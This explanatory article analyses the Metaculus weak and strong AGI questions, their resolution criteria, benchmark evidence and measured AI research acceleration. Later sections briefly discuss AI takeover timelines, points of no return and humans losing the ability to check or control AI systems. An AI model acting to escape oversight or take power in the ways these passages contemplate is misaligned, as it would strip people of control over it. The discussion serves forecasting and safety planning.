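# Criticism of the Metaculus AGI questions as proxies for transformative or dangerous AI

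## What the two Metaculus questions ask and how they are settled

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform whose members estimate whether and when future events will happen. Two of its longest-running questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The weak question is about the first "weakly general AI system", and the strong question is about the first "general AI system". Journalists and AI safety researchers often cite the resulting dates as forecasts for AGI. But each question depends on four tests, none of which measures AI's effects on the economy, the pace of research or anyone's safety. Critics have complained since 2020 that the tests don't closely match what people want to know.

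### How the site produces a date

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can sign up and forecast. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site scores members in a way meant to reward them for stating their true beliefs, and it is not a prediction market. On a "when" question, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts by taking their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. The date that people quote is this community median, by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have resolved.

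Each Metaculus question is resolved according to its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how it is settled. Forecasters are scored only against those criteria, so someone who thinks they describe AGI poorly still has good reason to forecast according to them. It is unknown how many forecasters have read the criteria closely enough to do this.

### The weak question

The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020 and is set to close on 1 January 2200, so no deadline will force an answer in any current forecaster's lifetime. The site credits it only to "Anthony", which is Aguirre's username. The word "weakly" came later; the question's old web address still contains "artificial general intelligence system", and the early criteria also defined "an artificial general intelligence".

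Under those early criteria, a single system had to do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test (judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner competition was a contest for chatbots that ran until 2019. Its silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges over text alone, and no program ever won it.
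- **Common sense in language.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to work out what "it" is. The criteria suggest the Winogrande question set, or a comparable one on which people also score 90% or more.
- **School mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the exam pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800.
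- **Learning a game.** It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The game gives a player almost no points until a long run of moves has gone right, and early game-learning programs got nowhere with it.

The conversation test is hard to settle because the contest that defined it no longer runs. Metaculus has a separate question on this test, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* A stored copy shows the question closed to forecasts but not yet resolved, with the community forecast at 60%.

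The early text of the SAT criterion allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data, but any amount of other mathematics. The limit was meant to distinguish systems that could do the mathematics from those that had seen the answers. It was also almost unworkable, since companies train large language models on huge scrapes of the web. On the prediction market Manifold, a commenter on the spin-off question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet that every current model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody would bother to remove them for the sake of "some Metaculus criteria". Another commenter replied that the market would follow expert consensus rather than Metaculus's strict wording. By February 2026, the Metaculus text no longer included the limit. That leaves the Atari game as the only criterion in the weak AGI question that restricts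 how a system learned, rather than what it can do.

### The strong question

By mid-2020, forecasters were objecting that the first question's criteria were far from any standard meaning of AGI. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, drafted a second question and asked for comments on it. That question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August. Its original title, preserved in an old Metaculus URL, included the words "stronger operationalization". An operationalization is a set of observable conditions for a vague idea, and Barnett wanted to write a more demanding one.

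Manifold hosts a mirror of the question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves an earlier version of the text in full. The tasks no longer have to be easy for a college graduate. It is enough that "at least some humans" can complete them. The four are:

- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which both sides can send text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine.
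- **Robotics.** Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble, on its own and to a satisfactory standard, a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. (The real car raced in 1979. The "circa-2021" in the criteria refers to the kit.)
- **Breadth of knowledge.** It must average at least 90% on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that most people know as MMLU. This is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.
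- **Programming.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding problems also by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. The measure is "top-1 strict accuracy". Strict means that a program counts only if it passes every test case, and top-1 means that the system submits one answer per problem and can't generate twenty and keep the best.

This text has also changed. The version on Manifold requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. Alvin Ånestrand still quoted the 75% minimum in a February 2025 post, an extract of which is on Longterm Wiki. The copy of 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. The change is small, but a system that averaged 92% and scored 60% in one subject would have failed the MMLU requirement under the old wording and would pass it under the new one.

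The question must also have been revised earlier. It opened in August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, so at least those two criteria were added after forecasting had begun. A chart of the question's median since 2020 therefore doesn't quite track opinion about one fixed event.

### The "unified" clause

Both questions define a single system in nearly the same paragraph. In the weak version, the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress aloud while it plays the game. In the strong version, the examples are explaining an answer on the question set and identifying objects while building the car. According to a note in brackets, the requirement is meant to rule out a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks, not to test introspection.

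One system has to meet all four criteria, which excludes four separate programs behind one chat window and the combined achievements of different companies' models. It is much less clear whether this excludes a single network trained on each of the four tasks in turn, and nothing in the wording forbids it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The strong question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. The version on Manifold lists them:

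1. Someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them.
3. A special committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith.

Under the second route, a developer's statement could settle the question without anyone outside the company seeing a model car assembled. Under the third, a three-person committee can settle it without a demonstration or a developer's statement. The weak question, as Aguirre originally worded it, also has the first two routes, but it uses the same kind of committee only when people disagree about whether a system qualifies.

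Under the strong criteria, a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car, and so is a "sufficiently similar" one. But the criteria also require the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", and one success is little evidence of reliability. The early text of the weak question also uses the word "reliably" but does not say that a single demonstration is enough.

Under the strong criteria, Metaculus's staff have one explicit job, judging whether a given Turing test was well designed. This gives them considerable discretion, because the criteria don't specify the number of judges, their expertise or the share of them that the machine has to fool. A two-hour conversation with bored judges would be much easier to pass than one with experts who know how language models fail.

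The resolution date can also be well before the decision. The strong question resolves to the first day on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report described the system and its capabilities. If a company described a system in March and the committee approved it in November, the question would resolve to March. Anyone hoping to use the question as an alarm could therefore learn the official date of "general AI" months after it had passed without much notice.

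### Whether either question has resolved

The latest available copy of the Metaculus listing, from October 2026, shows both questions open, with live forecasts rather than the "resolved" label given to settled questions. Their status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The community medians in the October listing were 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. So neither remark satisfies the strong question's second route, which requires the developers to state that their system can meet the question's specific criteria. Huang's company also didn't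 develop the model. An executive at a leading AI company can therefore say publicly that AGI exists while both AGI questions stay open, without contradiction.

### What a proxy is and how it fails

The four tests in each question are a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. The essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a market on a presidential election that resolves according to credible media reports. Those reports almost always match the actual result, so the substitution does little harm. A proxy causes more trouble the further a question's literal wording departs from its intended meaning.

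Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that a title should match the resolution conditions and should not mislead readers about how the question might resolve. A checklist for approving questions on Metaculus has reviewers confirm that the title is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. Adding "weakly" to the first question's title brought it closer to that standard. The second question's title refers to "the first general AI system", which is a large claim to base on a chat, a model car and two benchmarks.

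Planners who use the questions as proxies usually want to forecast either transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or AI that is dangerous whether or not it transforms the economy. The questions can fail as proxies by resolving well before or well after such AI arrives.

A false positive occurs when a system meets the criteria but is neither transformative nor dangerous. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on Winograd sentences, SAT papers, chat and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the model passes all four tests. The weak question would resolve, but employers, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among common faults, and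 this example would fit either description.

A false negative occurs when a transformative or dangerous system exists but does not meet the criteria. Suppose an AI takes over most of the research at a leading AI company, and each generation of models arrives faster than the last, but no robot under the AI's control can assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari. The strong question stays open, and its median forecast date may still be years away.

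## How the criteria could be met by a system that changes little

The criteria could produce a false positive because the tests are small and require no discoveries. A Winograd sentence takes a person seconds, an SAT mathematics section takes under an hour and a half, and the strong question's conversation ends after two hours. Learning the Atari game may take up to 100 hours, but it is only one game. Every item in the SAT, MMLU and APPS has a known answer. A network trained only to pass the tests could therefore settle a question about the first "general AI system" without being able to run a project, do research or hold down a job.

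In a March 2023 comment under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, David Mathers argued that the definitions require nothing inherently transformative, such as automating all labour. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small prediction market on Manifold, raises the concern that even under the strong question, a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still count. In a stored copy, traders put the chance of a "yes" at 76%, though they were betting on whether the market's creator would one day find it absurd to call the winning system AGI.

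### Whether a system that passes everything must be general

In an online exchange, a defender of the forecasts cited the Metaculus dates as a warning of catastrophe. A critic replied that none of the listed tasks is dangerous, so a system that can do them needn't be dangerous either. The critic is right that a good SAT score, for example, doesn't imply danger, but the dates could still be a useful proxy if AI that can pass the tests tends to arrive at about the same time as AI that can do serious harm. The critic's remark leaves that question open. Forecasters seem to think the interval is fairly short. On a separate question about the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, loosely AI far beyond human ability, the Metaculus listing gives a median of 28.1 months and a range from about eight months to nearly ten years.

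The defender answered that the four tests are so different that one system able to pass them all must be able to do many other things. The defender thought these would include AI research, and that AI would then improve itself rapidly. The history of language models gives some support to the claim about breadth. Models that do well on Winograd sentences and SAT papers can also translate and write code, because developers made them by training large networks on a lot of varied text. Inferring that such a system could do AI research is a much bigger leap, because none of the four tests involves choosing a problem or noticing that a result isn't worth having.

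The defender took the word "unified" to rule out training a system for only those tasks. The critic replied that someone could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 (train it further on a narrow set of examples) on SAT problems, Winogrande items and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would handle all of them, with no separate game-playing part, and it could still talk about its moves. The critic added that fine-tuning on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar ones. The defender accepted the point about the wording and objected only that nobody seemed to be doing this.

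The critic is right about the wording, but the example supports the original argument less than it first seems to. GPT-5 was broadly capable before anyone tuned it, so the result would be GPT-5 with the added ability to play an Atari game. The useless machine described in the original argument would be harder to build, because the conversation test is difficult to pass without broad knowledge of how people talk. More likely, tuning would cause the question to resolve without teaching planners anything they hadn't already learned when the underlying model came out.

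The critic also suspected that a laboratory might tune a model for the tests to get headlines. The rules make this fairly easy, since a credible statement from the developers can be enough. But no laboratory is known to have tried in the almost seven years that the weak question has been open.

Choosing a more relevant subject for the test wouldn't necessarily help. Another Metaculus question, meant to capture AI that can improve itself, resolves when a system could, on request, build a programming system that can itself write a deep-learning speech transcriber from scratch. Some commenters think that current models already qualify. Public speech recordings, a standard network design and a training script of under 100 lines would be enough, and any modern coding model can write the script. The transcriber would be mediocre, but the criterion doesn't require it to be better than existing ones.

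In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that the strong definition leaves out new scientific insight and long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps over a long period. A broadly capable model could therefore meet the definition without anyone gaming the tests, and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research. This is the more serious version of the false-positive argument, and it can be partly checked against the record of which models passed which tests and what else those models could do. Todd also thinks that the robotics criterion makes the definition too strict.

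### What passing the weak tests has shown

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of the weak question's criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Because these are three different models, the tally doesn't show that any single system had met all three criteria, although one would expect a newer model to do what its predecessors could.

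Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Mollick returned to the subject in March and pointed out that Metaculus forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That is strange for a forecast of general capability, given how much AI improved in those years. It makes more sense if the forecasters were focusing on the question's detailed criteria, especially the one involving an old video game that few AI companies had a commercial reason to care about.

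#### Conversation

The Turing test criterion has the best evidence behind it. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine. They took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans and 22% for ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot.

Their 2025 study, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, used a stricter design. Each judge held two conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to say which was the person. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, reports that 284 participants each completed eight five-minute rounds, with the conversations side by side on a split screen. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same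 instructions, was picked 56% of the time. Without the persona the models did much worse, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

The result is real but limited to short, casual chat. In the 2024 study, the judges' reasoning suggested that style and social manner mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense. *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on detecting deception by AI, remarks that models now routinely pass casual imitation games and that few researchers take this as evidence of robust intelligence. The outcome also depends on who is judging. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a language model passing a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for it because less Finnish text is available for training. The paper also describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but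 couldn't talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing.

Whether GPT-4.5 would have won the Loebner silver medal is therefore arguable. In May 2023 the post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Loebner criterion the hardest of the four weak AGI criteria, because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. By Mollick's count, it was met before the Atari criterion.

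#### Winograd sentences and the SAT

Mollick gave GPT-3 too much credit. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, reports a score of just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences but only about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set that the criteria suggest. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in OpenAI's technical report of March 2023, still below the required 90%. Newer models have very likely passed 90%. Even so, GPT-3 came close to human scores on the original sentences in 2020, when it could not have done an office job. This is decent evidence that the test measures something much narrower than the common sense people use at work.

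In the same technical report, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the roughly 600 that the criterion requires. Strictly, the system must work from images of the pages alone, whereas OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them. This difference hardly matters now, because current models can do mathematics far beyond the criterion, and passing it has long since stopped distinguishing leading models. By August 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* was describing "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI".

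#### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Of the weak question's criteria, *Montezuma's Revenge* is the one where a general model's success would be most recent. In a September 2026 video, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached level 3 of the game, with pauses. The video's creator doubted that the run met the question's detailed requirements.

There are good reasons to doubt that Astra's run meets the criterion. Reaching level 3 doesn't in itself show that Astra explored all 24 rooms. The criterion also allows only the screen image and the standard controls, which may rule out pausing the game. Pauses can hide how long the model spends thinking. Notebookcheck reports that when the same model played the puzzle game *Portal*, the game froze whenever Astra needed to think, and roughly 24 hours of raw footage became a finished video of about two hours. One could argue that the 100-hour limit covers only play, not thinking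 time, and the phrase "real-time play" doesn't clearly settle the question.

Even a clean run might not show much about learning, which the criterion is meant to test. Because the game is famous and dates from 1984, a language model may have been trained on walkthroughs of it. A developer could also train a system on very similar games first, then spend fewer than 100 hours on this one.

Astra's results on games it hadn't seen are better evidence that it can learn. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's tools for managing its memory, and 62.7% with a plain set-up that lets a model carry forward only its own notes. With OpenAI's tools, it needed fewer actions than the median human on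 96% of levels. These results are evidence against the view that Astra is a narrow system drilled on one Atari game. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, noting that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Where the strong tests stand

Leading models have met one of the strong criteria, the average score on MMLU. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using a method that sampled 32 answers to each question, and OpenAI reported 92.3% for its o1 model in September 2024. It is harder to tell whether any model has met the APPS coding criterion, because developers rarely publish APPS scores any more. A model may have passed 90% on the interview-level problems without anyone recording it.

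No developer is known to have demonstrated the other two, the two-hour adversarial test and the model car. Five-minute text conversations with ordinary participants are poor evidence about the adversarial test, and the model car requires a robot as well as an AI model. A system that passed all four would have shown considerably more than the weak question requires, since long hostile questioning is hard to prepare for by drilling, but it would not have shown that it could finish a month's work.

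### How models that pass the tests do at paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. By then, GPT-4.5 had passed the five-minute Turing test and models had passed the SAT and MMLU thresholds, so most of the criteria that software alone could meet had been met. This contrast strongly supported Todd's objection at the time.

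Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 and reached level 3 of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it has perhaps the best public claim to meeting the last weak criterion, yet it completes only about one freelance project in five to a professional standard. This falls well short of doing most remote jobs, especially since a job involves more than separate projects, but it is too much paid work for Astra to count as a system that changes little.

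Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November 2026, is less favourable. The research group gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The tasks are a small sample from one organisation, whose own staff set the standard, but a gap that size is hard to explain if benchmarks capture what matters at work. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are close to the weaknesses Todd had in mind.

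AI systems still do better on tests than in jobs, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year. So the longer the Atari game keeps the weak question open, the less likely the question is to resolve on a system that changes little. If a laboratory had tuned a model to finish the game in October 2025, the question would have resolved on a system that could do almost no freelance work to a professional standard. If it resolves around its current median of September 2027, the system responsible will probably be able to do a good deal of paid work, even though none of the four tests requires it.

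## How dangerous or powerful AI could arrive while the questions stay open

AI has improved greatly at paid work while an Atari game has helped keep the weak question open. According to the false-negative argument, AI could likewise become transformative or dangerous while the questions stay open because nobody has passed a required test, or nobody has bothered to run it. This might happen for several separate reasons, some of which would cause a much longer delay than others.

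### The model car

The strong question requires a system to assemble a model car, so an AI that can only do desk work can't resolve it. In an online exchange about the two questions, one critic thought that an AI that could automate all knowledge work but not control a robot body would "still be quite transformative", while accepting that some reasonable definitions of AGI require a machine to match people at manual tasks. The critic is surely right that such a system would be transformative, since it could replace programmers, accountants and AI researchers.

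The delay between such an AI arriving and the question resolving might not be long. An AI that could do all desk work could also do robotics research, and the criteria allow it suitable robot hardware, so it would only have to learn to control the robot. But experiments with physical machines are slow, and someone would have to decide that testing whether the AI can assemble a model Ferrari was worth the effort. The three-person committee could vote that a system qualifies without a demonstration, but that would stretch the wording of the criteria if the system had never controlled a robot.

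### Refusals

The same critic relayed an argument from the comments under one of the Metaculus questions. Companies train language models to refuse some requests, so a judge in a Turing test can ask for help with a weapon and recognise the machine by its stiff, lecturing refusal. The model would fail however intelligent it was, and in theory models could keep failing this way after AGI had arrived.

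The other commenter agreed about refusals but took the problem as a reason to expect later dates. This commenter had called the community medians of the time, 2027 for the weak question and 2032 for the strong one, "highly unreasonable" given the criteria, and mainly blamed the forecasters for not reading the questions, whereas the first critic thought the questions were badly designed.

Refusals are probably the easiest obstacle to remove. Most people would also decline to explain how to make a weapon, so a model is recognizable by how it refuses, and a developer could train it to refuse the way a person would. A developer could also enter a version without the usual safeguards, but would have to want to do so.

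### Building, testing and announcing

Both questions are, by their titles, about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system that would pass doesn't count if OpenAI, say, could easily build it but hasn't. For the strong question, a developer's credible statement can replace a demonstration, but the statement must be about a system that exists.

Secrecy could cause a longer delay. The official date is that of the first public report, so if a company used a qualifying system privately from 2027 and the news leaked in 2029, the official date would be 2029. A forecast of 2029 would score well, even though anyone who had relied on it for planning would have been two years late.

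AI companies already hold back their best models for a while. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when the data include these unreleased models.

### One dangerous ability

Each question requires a single system to pass four different tests, but a system needs only one ability to do serious harm. A model that could break into the networks of hospitals and power companies would be dangerous even if it played Atari games badly and couldn't pick up a screwdriver. Even if there were no secrecy and somebody ran all eight tests on every new model the day it was finished, they could still miss the danger. The criterion closest to hacking is the APPS set of coding problems, and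 a model could solve all of them without being able to break into anything.

The argument is weaker for transformative AI, since a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would presumably require AI that is good at many kinds of work.

### What happened in 2026

#### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025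 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

The estimate is shaky. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,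 so readers can't check it.

None of the Metaculus criteria measures the pace of AI research. Both questions were still open in the October listing, after most of the acceleration that METR measured had happened. That order would change only if someone later decided that an earlier system qualified and backdated the resolution.

#### New theorems

Planned Obsolescence described how AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems by August 2026, yet the two questions were still open in October. Both test mathematics only through the SAT and a few MMLU subjects, so a system could repeatedly solve famous open problems without bringing either question closer to resolving.

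### Dangerous is not the same as transformative

Arguably, none of this amounts to an economic transformation. Faster research at one company and several obscure theorems are not comparable to the industrial revolution, and even the best AI agent completes fewer than half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard. If the questions are judged as proxies for transformative AI, the fact that they stayed open in 2026 is not a false negative.

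Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. During that time, companies have to release the system, regulators have to allow it, and employers have to fit it into their work. The gap could be short or last years.

AI can become dangerous well before it becomes transformative, because a criminal with a capable hacking model could do harm without any wider transformation. The critics have a better case here, since the arrival of such a model wouldn't resolve either question. It also wouldn't mean that catastrophe was close, because the networks it attacked would usually have defenders. On the separate risk from automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk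 from the company's mid-July models was low.

The acceleration at Anthropic is harder to classify. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, notes that in some economic models automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. If those models are right, a doubling of the pace is an early sign of something both dangerous and transformative, but experts disagree about whether they are. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who expect rapid acceleration and a loss of human ability to understand and control AI, and others who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

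### Forecasting the risky event itself

Some critics would drop the tests and forecast the outcomes they are worried about. A commenter suggested this to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, after it published forecasts for AGI defined by an adversarial Turing test. The commenter objected that people might still find ways to tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A system could also pass the test but be too expensive or too heavily regulated to have much effect.

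The commenter also objected to estimating risk in two steps, first the chance of AGI and then the chance of catastrophe given AGI, because a catastrophe could happen without AGI. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 40% chance that a system passes the test by 2035, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. The two-step estimate is then 2%. But if there is also a 2% risk in the other 60% of cases, the total is 3.2%, and the two-step estimate leaves out more than a third of it.

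Samotsvety replied that it knew the definition was imperfect and had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter, to avoid annoying edge cases. The commenter accepted this as fair, and it is a sensible solution for a small group whose members talk to one another. It wouldn't work as well on Metaculus, which scores nearly 2,000 strangers against the written criteria, because they might each interpret the spirit differently.

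#### Catastrophe and points of no return

The commenter suggested forecasting either the date on which humans lose power to AI or an earlier "point of no return", after which they could no longer prevent it. Metaculus already has a question about an even worse outcome, whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Its listing shows a community forecast of 1%, from 168 forecasters. If humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to resolve the question, so a forecaster who says 1% when the real risk is 20% can gain points but not lose them. The scoring therefore gives forecasters no reason to take the risk seriously.

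A point of no return would come earlier, so forecasting it would be more useful, but it's hard to say what people would see when it happened. It might be the day a company began to rely on AI systems that its staff could no longer check. People could argue about whether that day had come until the harm became obvious, when it would by definition be too late to go back.

#### Automated AI research

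Automated AI research is a better target than either, because it should come earlier and leave more evidence. In the exchange about whether the Metaculus tests imply danger, both sides came to favour it. The critic of the forecasts wanted any such question to require significant, quantifiable breakthroughs, and warned that defining these would take a lot of work. The defender worried that the question might not resolve until the world had crossed a point of no return.

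The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has attempted a forecast of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November all the forecasters said this would "likely" happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, which puts each forecaster's median no later than the end of that year. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

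They started from METR's report, from which they estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (Eighty per cent of the extra speed in METR's figure of 1.9 comes to about 0.7.) They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
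| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several rely on data from the same company. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, that several of the simple methods leave out the effect of further automation, and that employees' reports may be too optimistic. Their own model had also done badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and they could not firmly explain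 why it was wrong. Also in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. The forecast then moved substantially within three months, and it could easily move again.

If they are right, the superhuman researcher will arrive about three years before the strong question's median of November 2030. This is the false negative critics describe, but the comparison overstates the gap because the Metaculus median predates METR's report and comes from different people. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would probably expect them to work out how to assemble a model car well before 2030.

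#### Confirmation that comes too late

The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is hard to apply because it depends on what a company would prefer to do, and no company is likely to fire its researchers to test it. An outsider would have to judge from internal evidence, which takes time. In a review published on 5 November, METR's evaluators, who had unusually good access, could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

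A delay of several months may be too long. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Most people would consider that extreme, but even if the true figure were two or three years, such a delay would use up much of the time available to respond.

Full automation may also be the wrong thing to wait for. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A question about the pace of progress would avoid this problem. Forecasters could predict, for example, when an outside evaluator will first estimate that a leading company is improving its models at three times the historical rate. Such a question could resolve while people still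 had time to act, but forecasters would be unable to check the evaluator's estimate as long as companies can redact the key evidence.

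## How the criteria differ from transformative AI, and what that means for safety planning

People who plan AI safety work often cite the Metaculus dates as estimates of when AI will change the world. The four tests in each question concern what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is usually defined by its effects. Even the same person's forecasts for the two can differ by decades.

### Definitions by effects

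The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined it as AI that "precipitates" a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

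- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

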